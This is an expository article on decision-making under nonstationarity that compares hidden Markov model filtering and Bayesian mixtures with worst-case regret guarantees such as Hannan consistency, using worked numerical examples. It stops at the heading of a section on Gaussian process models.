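# Robustness to nonstationarity in sequential decisions: worst-case regret and the fragility of finite hidden Markov models

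## Repeated choices, hidden Markov models and Bayesian learners

Robustness to nonstationarity is a decision-maker's ability to keep choosing well when the process behind its observations changes over time. Decision theorists, epistemologists and learning theorists have approached it in two ways. The first is to reason within a probability model of the change. A common choice is the hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state of the world occasionally switches, changing the odds of what the decision-maker sees. The second is to assume nothing about where the observations come from and seek a guarantee that holds for every sequence. Some sequences defeat every strategy, so the guarantee is relative: the decision-maker will not lose much more than the best strategy on some list. The two approaches can conflict, because a learner may reason faultlessly within its model while the world does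 something the model does not allow for.

### The protocol and two ways of keeping score

In each round the learner makes a choice, the outcome appears, and the learner incurs a loss, a number that scores the choice against the outcome (lower is better). Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, describe this as a game between nature and a learner, whose strategy is a rule that turns everything seen so far into the next choice. In their version the learner also receives some input before choosing, as a doctor sees test results before making a diagnosis. The examples below have no inputs. Their outcomes are 0 or 1, and the learner sees each outcome in full, so it can always work out the loss from the other choice. Sometimes the learner also has experts. In this literature, an expert is any strategy or forecaster whose advice the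 learner sees before choosing, and the advice need not be good.

Two losses are enough for most purposes. The 0–1 loss is 1 for a wrong guess and 0 for a right one. If the outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and the learner guesses 1 every time, its total loss is 0 + 0 + 1 = 1.

The log loss scores a probability instead of a guess. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, measured in nats. A forecaster who gives the outcome 1 a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105 nats if a 1 occurs and −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.303 nats if a 0 occurs. One who always answers "one half" has a loss of 0.693 nats either way. The log loss has no upper bound, and it is infinite when the forecaster gave probability zero to the outcome that occurred. The 0–1 loss never exceeds 1 in a round.

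Log loss is also convenient because it adds up over a sequence. The probabilities a forecaster gives to successive outcomes multiply to give the probability of the whole sequence, so their logarithms sum. Koolen (2011) points out in *Combining strategies efficiently* that keeping the total log loss low is therefore the same as giving the observed sequence a high probability.

### What counts as change

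In probability theory, a process is (strictly) stationary if, for every length t, a run of t successive values has the same joint distribution whenever the run begins (Min and Russo, 2023, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning*). A stationary process can include a hidden condition that flips back and forth forever, as long as the probability law of the flipping does not change over time.

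Bandit researchers use "nonstationary" differently from probabilists. A bandit is a problem of repeated choice among several options in which the learner sees only the result of the option it chooses. Bandit researchers call the problem nonstationary when the state of the environment may change between rounds. Min and Russo warn readers that the two meanings differ. A process is nonstationary in the probabilist's sense only if it differs between times in ways one could predict beforehand, such as rewards that are lower at night than by day.

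Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, argue that the bandit usage does not classify problems consistently. Suppose that in every round nature redraws an option's chance of paying out, setting it to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If we describe the option by its current chance, that chance changes between rounds half the time, and the problem is nonstationary. If we describe it by its payouts alone, they are independent tosses of a fair coin, and the problem is stationary. A player could not tell the two descriptions apart. Liu and his co-authors conclude that a definition should depend on what the learner can experience, not on a hidden sequence chosen by the modeller. *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) gives such a definition, calling a bandit stationary if its rewards are exchangeable, which means that reordering a run of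 rewards does not change its probability.

All of these definitions assume that the outcomes have a probability distribution. Robustness requires a broader definition, so nonstationarity here means change over time in whatever produces the outcomes, including change that follows no probability law. The outcome sequence is the sequence of outcomes that actually occurs, with no assumption about what produced it.

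Change hurts a decision-maker when it alters which choice is best, so not every change makes the learner's task harder. Min and Russo simulate a test of two options whose rewards share a volatile common component, while the difference between the options drifts slowly. The rewards swing wildly, but in the run they plot the better option changes only five times in 1,000 periods. The algorithms they tried were sensitive to the speed of the slow drift and hardly at all to the speed of the common swings.

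### The hidden Markov model

Much real change comes in regimes, where one condition persists for a while and then another replaces it. A hidden Markov model (HMM) represents this kind of change. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, list its parts: a set of states, a probability of starting in each state, a table of transition probabilities between states, and, for each state, a distribution over the outcomes it emits. The model's two assumptions are that the next state depends only on the present state and that each outcome depends only on the state that emits it. In their example, taken from Jason Eisner, a climatologist in 2799 has lost the weather records for one Baltimore summer but has a diary of how many ice creams a man ate each day. The weather (hot or cold) is the hidden state, and the number he ate each day is the outcome.

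A hidden Markov model (HMM) is finite if it has finitely many states. An HMM generates data by drawing a first state, drawing an outcome that depends on that state, drawing the next state from the transition probabilities, and so on. *Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (2020) applies the same process to decisions. The rewards depend on a hidden state that changes according to fixed transition probabilities, whatever the learner does.

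The running example has two states, A and B. State A emits a 1 with probability 0.9, and state B emits a 1 with probability 0.1. The first state is A or B with equal probability. After each round the state switches with probability 0.1, so a regime lasts ten rounds on average. The outcomes therefore tend to come in stretches of mostly 1s or mostly 0s, and the learner's difficulty is telling a stray exception from the start of a new regime.

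The example is stationary in the probabilist's sense, since A and B are equally likely at every date. But it is not exchangeable, and someone watching the outcomes has good reason to speak of change. If the switching probability is one half, the state is a fresh coin toss each round, as in the puzzle of Liu et al. The outcome is then a fresh coin toss too, and the observer no longer has that reason.

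### Filtering: two steps per round

The learner never sees the state, but it can keep a running probability for each state in the light of the outcomes so far. This calculation is the filter. It has two steps, which Koolen and de Rooij (2008), in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*, call the loss update and forward propagation:

1. Reweight. Multiply the probability of each state by the probability with which that state emits the outcome just seen, and rescale the results so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
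2. Move. Apply the transition probabilities, since the state may switch before the next outcome.

In the running example one number is enough. Let p be the probability of state A before the outcome of the current round. The forecast, that is the probability that this outcome will be a 1, averages the two states' emission probabilities:

0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p.

If a 1 occurs, reweighting turns p into p′ = 0.9p / (0.1 + 0.8p). If a 0 occurs, it turns p into p′ = 0.1p / (0.9 − 0.8p). After the move, p for the next round is 0.9p′ + 0.1(1 − p′) = 0.1 + 0.8p′.

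Suppose that the outcomes are 1, 1, 0. In round 1, p is 0.5 and so is the forecast. The 1 raises the probability of A to 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9, and the possibility of a switch brings it back to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The other rounds go the same way:

| Round | Probability of A before the outcome | Forecast of a 1 | Outcome | Probability of A after reweighting | Probability of A after the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
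| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 2 | 0.820 | 0.756 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.881 |
| 3 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0 | 0.451 | 0.461 |

The single 0 in round 3 was enough to undo the two 1s before it, and the forecast for round 4 is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.461 ≈ 0.469. The forecast can change this quickly because of the second step, the move, which keeps the probability of A at most 0.9 after any number of 1s. By symmetry, the probability of A is also at least 0.1, so the forecast of a 1 always stays between 0.18 and 0.82. Without the move, a long run of 1s would push the probability of A so close to 1 that it would take an equally long run of 0s to bring it back down.

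The log losses of these three forecasts are −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693, −ln 0.756 ≈ 0.280 and, because a 0 occurred in the third round, −ln 0.195 ≈ 1.634. They sum to 2.606 nats, the negative logarithm of 0.0738, which is the probability the HMM gives to the sequence 1, 1, 0. The same outcomes in the order 1, 0, 1 have a probability of only 0.0482, so the process is not exchangeable.

One could also compute these probabilities without the filter, by summing over every possible path of hidden states, but two states and 100 rounds give 2¹⁰⁰ paths. Jurafsky and Martin note that, in general, N states and T outcomes give Nᵀ paths, whereas the recursive calculation takes a number of steps proportional to N²T. This efficiency is a large part of the HMM's appeal.

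### From forecast to choice

A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over models and updates it by Bayes' rule as outcomes arrive. In each round, it uses its current beliefs to forecast the outcome, then makes the choice with the lowest expected loss under that forecast. The forecast depends on the models and the data, but not on the loss.

Before round 4 of the example, the forecast probability of a 1 is 0.469. Under 0–1 loss, guessing 1 has an expected loss of 0.531 and guessing 0 an expected loss of 0.469, so the learner guesses 0. If failing to predict a 1 instead has a loss of 4, while a false alarm still has a loss of 1, the expected loss of guessing 0 rises to 4 × 0.469 ≈ 1.88, and the same learner with the same beliefs guesses 1. Under log loss, the learner chooses a probability to report, and its expected loss is lowest when it reports its forecast, so the second step leaves the forecast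 unchanged. (If the learner's forecast is f and it reports r, its expected loss is −f ln r − (1 − f) ln(1 − r), which is smallest at r = f.) The same is true of some other losses that score probabilities, such as the squared difference between the reported probability of a 1 and the outcome.

The distinction matters because, under 0–1 loss, a small error in belief can change the guess and add a whole unit of loss. Forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 lead to opposite guesses, even though they hardly differ in log loss.

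So far the learner has had one model and has been uncertain only about the state. Usually it will not know the switching probability either, and will spread its prior over several HMMs. Suppose it gives weight one half to the running example and one half to a variant that switches with probability 0.5, under which each three-round sequence has probability 0.125. After 1, 1, 0, the posterior weight of the first model is 0.0738 / (0.0738 + 0.125) ≈ 0.37. The two models' forecasts for round 4 are 0.469 and 0.5, and the learner averages them using the posterior weights to get about 0.488. A learner that forecasts this way is called a mixture forecaster.

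This advice is sound when the learner's models include the truth. *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, a polemical essay, argues that the Bayesian method does at least as well as any other if the data came from the prior, but that this assumption very rarely holds. The essay may be unfair to Bayesians, many of whom regard a prior as a statement of belief rather than a claim about how the world generates data, but it is fair to ask whether the assumption holds. A model class is misspecified when it does not contain the process that produces the outcomes, so an HMM with a fixed switching probability is misspecified when the rate of change itself changes.

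### Regret and the adversary

Regret measures the learner after the fact against a set of strategies called the comparator class. It is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best strategy in that class on the same outcome sequence. Suppose a Bayesian learner has the running example as its only model, the loss is 0–1, and the outcomes are 1, 1, 0. In round 1 its forecast is exactly one half, and we break the tie by having it guess 0, which is wrong. It guesses 1 in the next two rounds, which is right in round 2 and wrong in round 3, so its total loss is 2. If the comparators are "always guess 0", which loses 2, and "always guess 1", which loses 1, the regret is 2 − 1 = 1. The formal criterion must specify which comparators to use and how slowly regret must grow to count as small.

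The essay just mentioned gives a more everyday example. A man bets on horses after watching how other people bet, and his regret is the difference between his penalty and that of the best of them. He isn't guaranteed to win money, because the other bettors may know nothing about horses.

Low regret on every outcome sequence means low regret on the worst one, so it helps to imagine an adversary who picks that sequence. The adversary is a way to make sure no sequence is left out, and need not represent anyone hostile. An oblivious adversary fixes the entire sequence before round 1, while an adaptive adversary picks each outcome after seeing the learner's past choices.

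The difference between an oblivious and an adaptive adversary doesn't matter against a learner who never randomises. An oblivious adversary who knows the learner's rule can work out how it will respond to any outcomes, and can therefore write down in advance the same sequence that an adaptive adversary would have produced. The Bayesian learner above is predictable in this way once we fix how it breaks ties, so an adversary can anticipate and exploit each guess. If the learner instead tosses a coin to decide, an oblivious adversary may know the coin's bias but never learns how it landed, while an adaptive adversary knows how it landed in every earlier round.

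Adaptive adversaries also complicate the meaning of regret. Regret scores the comparators on the outcomes that occurred, but the adversary might have picked other outcomes if the learner had chosen differently. For example, regret scores "always guess 1" on the sequence that occurred, even though someone who always guessed 1 might have faced a different sequence.

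## What it means to do well on every sequence

No procedure can guarantee a low total loss on every outcome sequence. Suppose a fair coin determines each of T outcomes, and the learner is scored by 0–1 loss. Whatever rule the learner follows, each guess is wrong with probability one half, so the expected number of mistakes is T/2. This is an average over all 2ᵀ equally likely sequences, so for every rule there is at least one sequence on which its expected loss is at least T/2. The coin serves only to average over the sequences, so this conclusion holds whether or not real outcomes are random.

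*Conditional Universal Consistency*, a paper on learning in repeated games, makes the same point about a player who could average a payoff of 1 per round in a favourable case but can guarantee only 0. The player can still guarantee a relative result, an average payoff at least as high as if the player had known the long-run frequency of each outcome in advance.

### Regret and the order of the quantifiers

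Let yₜ be the outcome in round t, aₜ the learner's choice and ℓ(aₜ, yₜ) the loss. Each comparator c in the comparator class C makes its own choice cₜ in round t. The learner's regret after T rounds is

R_T = Σₜ ℓ(aₜ, yₜ) − min over c in C of Σₜ ℓ(cₜ, yₜ).

If the comparators are the two constant guesses and the loss is 0–1, the second term is the number of 0s or the number of 1s, whichever is smaller, because the better constant guess is wrong only when the rarer outcome occurs, as Kasy (2025) points out in *Adversarial online learning*. With seventy 1s and thirty 0s, the better constant guess loses 30, so a learner who makes 36 mistakes has a regret of 6. Regret can also be negative. On the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, …, a learner who happens to alternate in step makes no mistakes, while each constant guess is wrong in half the rounds.

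A procedure has sublinear worst-case regret if the maximum of R_T over all outcome sequences of length T is at most o(T). That is, for every ε > 0, there is a number of rounds T₀ such that the same procedure has R_T ≤ εT for every T ≥ T₀ and every sequence of T outcomes.

The learner must commit to its rule, though not to its guesses, before the adversary picks the outcomes. If the sequence were fixed first, the requirement would be trivial, because for every sequence there is a procedure that simply recites it. Wu and colleagues write the best achievable worst case as an infimum over strategies of a supremum over sequences. They show that swapping the two, which gives the advantage of choosing second to the learner instead of the adversary, can only lower the value or leave it the same.

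T₀ must also be fixed before the sequence is chosen, so the same T₀ has to work for every sequence. For example, a learner could guess 0 until the first 1 appears, in round k, then guess 1 for the next k² rounds before switching to a procedure with sublinear regret. On any single endless sequence, the phase of guessing 1 eventually ends if it occurs, and its effect on the average fades. But an adversary choosing a sequence of T rounds can put the first 1 at about round √T and follow it with 0s. The learner is then wrong in almost every round, "always guess 0" is wrong once, and the regret is close to T. The learner does well in the long run on each sequence, but no single T₀ works for all of them.

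### Hannan consistency

The criterion goes back to a 1957 paper by the statistician James Hannan, who had been an army weather forecaster in China during the Second World War. In *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010), he recalls searching old records for days that resembled the current one and forecasting whatever had usually come next. In his later strategies for repeated games, the player also uses past observations, playing at each stage a smoothed version of the best response to the frequencies of the opponent's earlier moves.

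Hannan measured such a strategy by its modified regret, which is the player's average loss minus the lowest average loss that a single fixed choice would have had, given how often the opponent made each move. This equals R_T divided by T when the comparators are fixed choices. In the example with seventy 1s, the learner's average loss is 0.36 and the best fixed choice's is 0.30, so the modified regret is 0.06.

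Gilliland and Ramamoorthi call a strategy Hannan consistent when the limit superior of its modified regret is at most zero, which means that it exceeds any given positive margin only finitely often. The stubborn learner would satisfy this condition if it were applied to each sequence separately. Shalizi, Klinkner and colleagues (2011), in *Adapting to Non-stationarity with Growing Expert Ensembles*, use the term for a stronger property, a regret bound of o(n) after n rounds that holds uniformly over outcome sequences. Gilliland, in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems*, reports that Hannan's own bounds also hold uniformly over the opponent's move sequences.

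The label came much later than the idea. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi think it may have first appeared in a 2001 article by the economists Hart and Mas-Colell, who credit the concept to Hannan. *Conditional Universal Consistency* calls the same property universal consistency and credits both Hannan and David Blackwell (1956) with the first procedures that have it. Computer scientists rediscovered Hannan's work in the 1990s, after several researchers had unknowingly reinvented his strategies.

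### Why a predictable guesser fails

Under 0–1 loss with two outcomes, no deterministic procedure has sublinear worst-case regret, even against the two constant guesses. The proof takes three steps.

1. A deterministic learner's guess in round t depends only on the outcomes before round t. The adversary can therefore compute it and set yₜ to the opposite. The learner is wrong in every round and loses T.
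2. In each round exactly one of the two constant guesses is wrong, so their total losses add up to T. The better one loses at most T/2.
3. The regret is at least T − T/2 = T/2.

The argument does not depend on how the learner arrives at its guesses. It covers both simple rules of thumb and Bayesian learners with elaborate models, provided they break ties in a fixed way.

Even a simple alternating sequence can make a learner wrong in every round. Suppose the learner guesses whichever outcome has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when the counts are level. It guesses 0 in round 1, so the adversary plays 1. Now 1 is ahead, so the learner guesses 1 and the adversary plays 0. The counts are level again and the cycle repeats, producing the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, …. Li, in a thesis on repeated games, studies this strategy in matching pennies, where one player tries to match the other's choice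 of heads or tails, and also finds that it isn't effective against every sequence of moves. According to Li, Hannan's remedy was to respond to a randomly perturbed version of the past frequencies.

### What private randomness changes

Suppose the learner guesses 1 with probability pₜ, and the adversary may know pₜ but must fix yₜ before seeing the result of the random draw. The learner's expected loss in the round is then |pₜ − yₜ|. The adversary can no longer make this equal to 1 unless pₜ is 0 or 1. If pₜ is close to one half, the adversary can raise the expected loss only slightly above one half.

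A learner who always tosses a fair coin has an expected regret of T/2 on the sequence 1, 1, 1, …. To do well on every sequence, the learner has to lean towards the outcome that has been more common, but gradually, so that a lead of one or two changes pₜ only a little. Under one such rule, which Kasy presents, the learner draws a value each round from a Bayesian posterior for the chance of a 1, starting from a uniform prior, and guesses 1 if the value is above one half. On the alternating sequence, this rule has an expected regret of about 3.5 after 100 rounds, whereas following the majority gives a regret of 50. Over all sequences, the rule's expected regret grows no faster than the square root of T, whether or not the prior is true.

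According to *Conditional Universal Consistency*, every universally consistent rule must randomise in some situations. This applies when the learner has to pick one of two guesses. If it may report a number between 0 and 1, with loss |pₜ − yₜ|, it can report pₜ without a random draw. Shalizi and colleagues make the same distinction. They bound the actual regret when averaging the experts' forecasts makes sense, and otherwise they randomise and bound the expected regret.

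One commenter on *Beyond Bayesians and Frequentists*, an essay comparing the two schools of statistics, objected that the secrecy of the draw is an unfair advantage. The adversary can read all of a deterministic learner's code, while the randomising learner gets a hidden source of random numbers. The essay's author replied that the assumption is a fair abstraction, since real learners can hide their random source. The objection has some force if the adversary stands for an indifferent world where nobody reads the learner's code. But a learner who follows the majority would fail on the alternating sequence even if the pattern arose by coincidence.

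Expected regret is an average over the learner's random draws, but a learner only gets one series of draws, so its actual loss may differ from its expected loss. If the learner draws independently each round and pₜ depends only on past outcomes, Hoeffding's inequality implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the actual loss exceeds the expected loss, the sum of the |pₜ − yₜ|, by no more than √(T ln(1/δ)/2). For 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.01, that is about 152 mistakes, or 1.5% of the rounds. Since the excess grows only as √T, a sublinear bound on the expected loss gives a sublinear bound on the actual loss that holds with high probability. The same limit on the excess applies against an adaptive adversary, by Azuma's inequality, which allows each round to depend on earlier draws.

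The fresh draws are essential. A learner could instead make one draw before round 1 and reuse it, taking a low number to mean "guess 1" in odd rounds and "guess 0" in even rounds. Each guess has the same probability as before, so the expected regret is just as low on every sequence fixed in advance. But on the alternating sequence, the learner is right almost every time if the number is low and wrong almost every time if it is high, so its regret is about −T/2 or T/2, with nearly equal chances. Shalizi and colleagues write that low expected regret implies low actual regret with high probability by Markov's inequality, but that inequality applies only to nonnegative quantities, and regret can be negative. The conclusion does hold for learners who draw afresh each round, by Hoeffding's inequality.

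### Limits on the comparators

Randomisation does not help if the comparators are too flexible. If a comparator may change its guess freely in every round, then on any sequence some comparator guesses every outcome correctly, and the regret equals the learner's total loss. When the outcomes are fair coin flips, every learner loses T/2 on average, so its expected loss must be at least T/2 on some sequence. Its worst-case regret is therefore linear in T.

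Expected regret can still grow linearly in T when the comparator is allowed somewhat fewer changes. Suppose the T rounds are divided into blocks of three and the comparator can change its guess only between blocks, so it makes fewer than T/3 changes. Three fair flips all agree with probability 1/4, and the best constant guess for a block then loses 0; otherwise it loses 1. The comparator's expected loss is therefore 0.75 per block and the learner's is 1.5, so the expected regret is T/4. A similar calculation with longer blocks gives linear regret for any number of changes proportional to T.

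*A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics* faces the same limit in its horse-betting example. It guarantees that average regret shrinks as √(ln N / T), where N is the number of other bettors. One reader objected that without any restriction, the number of candidate strategies grows exponentially with T, so the bound never shrinks. The author agreed, and described the extra strategies as "super-people" who copy a different bettor in each race. The original bound shrinks because it compares the learner only with the N actual bettors, not with every such combination of their bets.

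Learning theorists use four main restrictions. The table states each for comparators that report a number cₜ between 0 and 1, with loss |cₜ − yₜ|. The last column applies them to a learner who always reports 1 on a sequence of fifty 1s followed by fifty 0s.

| Kind of regret | What the learner competes with | Regret of "always 1" |
|---|---|---|
| Static regret | The best strategy with the same cₜ in every round | 0 |
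| Tracking regret | The best sequence in which cₜ changes at most m times | 50, for m ≥ 1 |
| Dynamic regret with limited total variation | The best sequence in which the sum of all the changes \|cₜ − cₜ₋₁\| is at most V | 50, for V ≥ 1 |
| Interval regret | The best constant on an interval of rounds, taking whichever interval gives the largest regret | 50 |

The learner in the table does not respond when the world changes, yet it has no static regret because every constant strategy loses 50 on this sequence. A guarantee against fixed strategies is therefore robust to nonstationarity only in the sense that it still holds when the world changes. It does not ensure that the learner keeps up with the change. Low regret of the other three kinds does require the learner to keep up.

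These three differ in the change they allow for. A comparator that drifts from 0 to 1 in equal steps over the whole period changes in every round, so a limit on the number of changes excludes it, but its total variation is only 1. Each change is at most 1 in size, so a comparator with m changes has total variation at most m. Interval regret needs no limit on changes set in advance, and a bound on it also bounds tracking regret. If the regret on every interval is at most B and the comparator changes at most m times, splitting the period at each change gives at most m + 1 intervals, so the tracking regret is at most (m + 1)B.

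With experts, the learner is compared with a sequence of experts instead of a sequence of numbers. Shalizi and colleagues define the tracking regret against a sequence of experts i₁, …, iₙ as the learner's total loss minus the total loss of following expert iₜ in each round t. They note that the usual theorems place no limit on how an expert's forecasts depend on past data, so even a single expert can be a demanding standard. For example, an expert who always repeats the last outcome makes at most two mistakes on the sequence in the table, so a learner who always reports 1 has a static regret of at least 48 if that expert is available. If all the experts predict badly, however, a guarantee against them means very little. Because conditions may come to differ from anything anticipated when the experts were set up, Shalizi and colleagues keep adding new experts trained on recent data.

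### Three criteria on one decision table

Minimising worst-case regret is one of three familiar ways to choose under uncertainty. The other two are minimising expected loss under a prior and minimising worst-case loss. All three can lead to different choices in the same decision. Suppose a decision-maker has relied on a pattern that may hold or break, and can keep trusting it, hedge, or buy insurance that costs 6 in either case.

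| Option | Loss if the pattern holds | Loss if it breaks | Expected loss (90% chance that it holds) | Worst-case loss | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 4 |
| Hedge | 2 | 7 | 2.5 | 7 | 2 |
| Insure | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6 | 6 |

Regret here is the loss minus the lowest loss in the same column (0 if the pattern holds, 6 if it breaks). The expected-loss rule leads to trusting the pattern, the worst-case-loss rule to buying the insurance, and the worst-case-regret rule to hedging. Someone who minimises expected loss will also hedge if they put the chance that the pattern holds between 20% and 60%. The justification still differs, because the regret calculation requires no probability.

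In repeated guessing, minimising the worst-case loss is a poor rule. The lowest worst-case expected loss is T/2, which a learner achieves by tossing a fair coin in every round. It keeps tossing even after a thousand 1s in a row, because any lean towards 1 would risk an expected loss above T/2 on some sequence. Minimising expected loss is only as good a rule as the prior it uses. If the prior makes all 2ᵀ sequences equally likely, every procedure has the same expected loss, so the rule gives no reason to choose one over another. If the prior favours some patterns, the learner can exploit them. But a learner that always takes the guess with the lowest expected loss and breaks ties in a fixed way is deterministic, so some sequence gives it a regret of T/2.

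Sublinear worst-case regret is also a weaker requirement than the lowest possible worst-case regret. Any procedure whose maximum regret grows more slowly than T meets it, which leaves many procedures to choose from.

### Regret as a criterion for a changing world

Hannan's guarantee holds for every sequence of moves, so it covers a changing opponent, but Gilliland and Ramamoorthi present it as a result about repeated games. Shalizi and colleagues give nonstationarity as their reason for adopting the criterion. For time series with complex nonstationarities, they write, low regret on each realisation is "a more appropriate goal than low prospective risk in expectation", where risk means the expected loss on new data. In a stationary process the relation between past and future is fixed, so a forecaster can learn it and achieve low risk. Under arbitrary and unknown change, they argue, bounding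 future risk would amount to solving the problem of induction.

Regret is called retrospective because it compares the learner with the best expert in hindsight, although the learner knows the bound on regret before round 1.

In a more recent co-authored post on norms of rationality, Clifton notes that people often judge heuristics for sequential prediction by how fast their worst-case regret, averaged over rounds, goes to zero, but doubts that this test offers much guidance when mistakes are irreversible. Kasy raises a similar doubt by asking whether a regret bound should console Bertrand Russell's chicken, which a man feeds every day until he wrings its neck.

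Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) compare Bayesian learners with learners who keep their regret low in asset markets with random payoffs. They call Bayesian learning fragile and no-regret learning more robust, because the latter requires less knowledge of the environment. But they also find that low regret does not ensure survival in the market. An investor whose regret grows only as the logarithm of T can still vanish from the market when competing with a Bayesian whose prior covers finitely many models and gives the correct one positive probability.

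## What Bayesian updating guarantees on every sequence

Under 0–1 loss, an adversary can make a Bayesian learner with a fixed tie-breaking rule wrong in every round. But when forecasts are scored by log loss, a Bayesian mixture forecaster's total loss is never much greater than that of any model to which its prior gives substantial weight, whatever outcomes occur.

### The cost of a prior weight

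Let the models have prior weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1, and let Pₖ(y) be the probability that model k gives to the whole outcome sequence y. The mixture forecaster gives the sequence a total probability of Q(y) = Σₖ wₖPₖ(y), because its forecast in each round is the ratio of Q after the new outcome to Q before it, and these ratios multiply out. A sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so for every model k and every sequence y,

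Q(y) ≥ wₖPₖ(y), and therefore −ln Q(y) ≤ −ln Pₖ(y) − ln wₖ.

The left side of the second inequality is the forecaster's total log loss, and −ln Pₖ(y) is model k's. The regret to model k is therefore at most −ln wₖ, for any number of rounds and with no assumption about the source of the outcomes. With 1,000 equally weighted models, the total regret is at most ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

The learner described earlier gave weight one half to the running example and one half to a variant that switches with probability 0.5. On the outcomes 1, 1, 0, the two models lose 2.606 and 2.079 nats, and the mixture loses 2.309. Its regret is 0.23 nats, below the limit of ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The regret reaches the limit when only one model gives the sequence any probability. For example, if 1,024 equally weighted models each assign probability 1 to a different binary sequence of length ten, the mixture loses ln 1,024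 ≈ 6.9 nats on every such sequence, and one model loses nothing.

An infinite list of models needs unequal weights. With wₖ = 1/(k(k+1)), the regret to the k-th model is at most ln(k(k+1)). Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, traces such mixtures to work by Zvonkin and Levin in 1970 and Solomonoff in 1978. The regret to each model is bounded, but there may be no single bound that holds for the whole list. Ryabko uses the list of all binary sequences that consist of 0s from some point on. A mixture has bounded regret to each sequence on this list. But any T outcomes begin some sequence on it, so no forecaster, Bayesian or not, can have sublinear worst-case regret to the whole list. The same is true for comparators that may change their guess freely in every round.

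### Continuous parameters

For a coin of unknown bias θ, each value of θ between 0 and 1 is a separate model. A continuous prior gives each model weight zero, so the bound −ln w is infinite. But neighbouring values of θ give nearly the same forecasts, and together they have positive weight.

Suppose the prior is uniform and k of the T outcomes are 1s. Integrating over θ gives the observed sequence probability 1/((T+1)·C(T,k)), where C(T,k) is the number of sequences with k 1s. Any given coin assigns the same probability to each of these sequences, and the total cannot exceed 1, so even the best coin assigns the observed sequence at most 1/C(T,k). The regret is therefore at most ln(T+1), or 9.2 nats after 10,000 rounds.

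The uniform prior has this much regret only when all the outcomes are the same. The Beta(½, ½) prior puts more weight near 0 and 1 and does better on such sequences. Its mixture is the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster, which *Efficient Tracking of Large Classes of Experts* (2011) uses as an example. After t rounds, k of which had outcome 1, it forecasts a 1 with probability (k + ½)/(t + 1), and its worst-case regret grows as ½ ln T. For independent outcomes with m possible values, Wu and colleagues give ((m−1)/2) ln T as the leading term of the lowest achievable worst-case regret.

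We can see why the number of parameters is multiplied by ½ ln T by roughly counting the models that the data can distinguish. With T outcomes, we can distinguish two values of a parameter if they differ by about 1/√T, so d parameters give roughly T^(d/2) distinguishable models. Spreading the prior evenly over them adds (d/2) ln T to the regret bound.

In 1987 Shtarkov found the forecaster with the lowest possible worst-case regret, as Kakade, Seeger and Foster recount in *Worst-Case Bounds for Gaussian Process Models*. For a fixed T, it assigns each sequence the highest probability that any model gives it, divided by the sum of these maxima over all sequences. Its regret on every sequence is the logarithm of that sum. Any other forecaster must give some sequence less probability, and so has more regret there. For a coin and three rounds, the lowest possible worst-case regret is 1.06 nats,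 compared with 1.16 for the Krichevsky–Trofimov forecaster and 1.39 for the uniform prior. According to *Asymptotically Minimax Regret by Bayes Mixtures* (2024), a mixture with the Jeffreys prior, which for a coin is Beta(½, ½), also attains the lowest possible worst-case regret asymptotically for Markov chains of fixed order. In these cases, the worst-case regret of Bayesian forecasting is close to the lowest that any method can achieve.

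### All hidden Markov models of a given size

An HMM with k states and m possible outcomes has k(k−1) free transition probabilities and k(m−1) free emission probabilities. Han, Jiang and Wu (2024), in *Prediction from compression for models with infinite memory*, bound the regret to all such HMMs at once. Along each path of hidden states, their forecaster estimates every state's transition and emission probabilities separately by adding 1 to each count, which corresponds to a uniform prior. It then sums over all paths.

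Suppose an HMM assigns the outcomes together with any hidden path at most e^B times the probability that the forecaster assigns them. Summing over the paths gives the same bound for the outcomes alone, so the regret is at most B.

With two states and two outcomes, all four dice are coins. A coin thrown n times adds at most ln(n+1) to the regret, and not knowing the first state adds ln 2. The sum is largest when the path visits both states equally often, and is then 35 nats over 10,000 rounds. This bound holds for every two-state HMM with binary outcomes, including the running example. For larger HMMs with binary outcomes, the same calculation gives the following bounds.

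| Hidden states | Free parameters | Regret after 10,000 rounds, at most | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 35 nats | 0.0035 |
| 10 | 100 | 566 nats | 0.057 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 6,306 nats | 0.63 |

A forecaster who always predicts one half loses 6,931 nats over the same period, so for 50 states the guarantee is of little use at this length. In general, Han and his co-authors bound the regret by a constant times k² ln(T/k²) + km ln(T/(km)). For a fixed number of states, the bound grows as ln T, but its coefficient grows with the square of the number of states. They also prove a lower bound of the same order for long enough sequences, so no other forecaster can improve on the bound by more than a constant factor.

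The mixture over all parameter values is also hard to compute. Filtering with a single HMM takes little computation, but the mixture has to track the counts along each path. The method of Han and colleagues takes a number of steps polynomial in T, with an exponent of order k² + km. Mixing the filters for a finite grid of N parameter settings takes less computation, and its regret to the best setting on the grid is at most ln N.

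A learner who does not know the number of states can use a prior over all sizes. Giving size k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) adds only ln 6 ≈ 1.8 nats to the regret relative to two-state HMMs. But no forecaster has sublinear worst-case regret relative to the class of all finite HMMs, because an HMM with T states can visit them in a fixed order and generate any given sequence of T outcomes with certainty.

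### Gaussian process models

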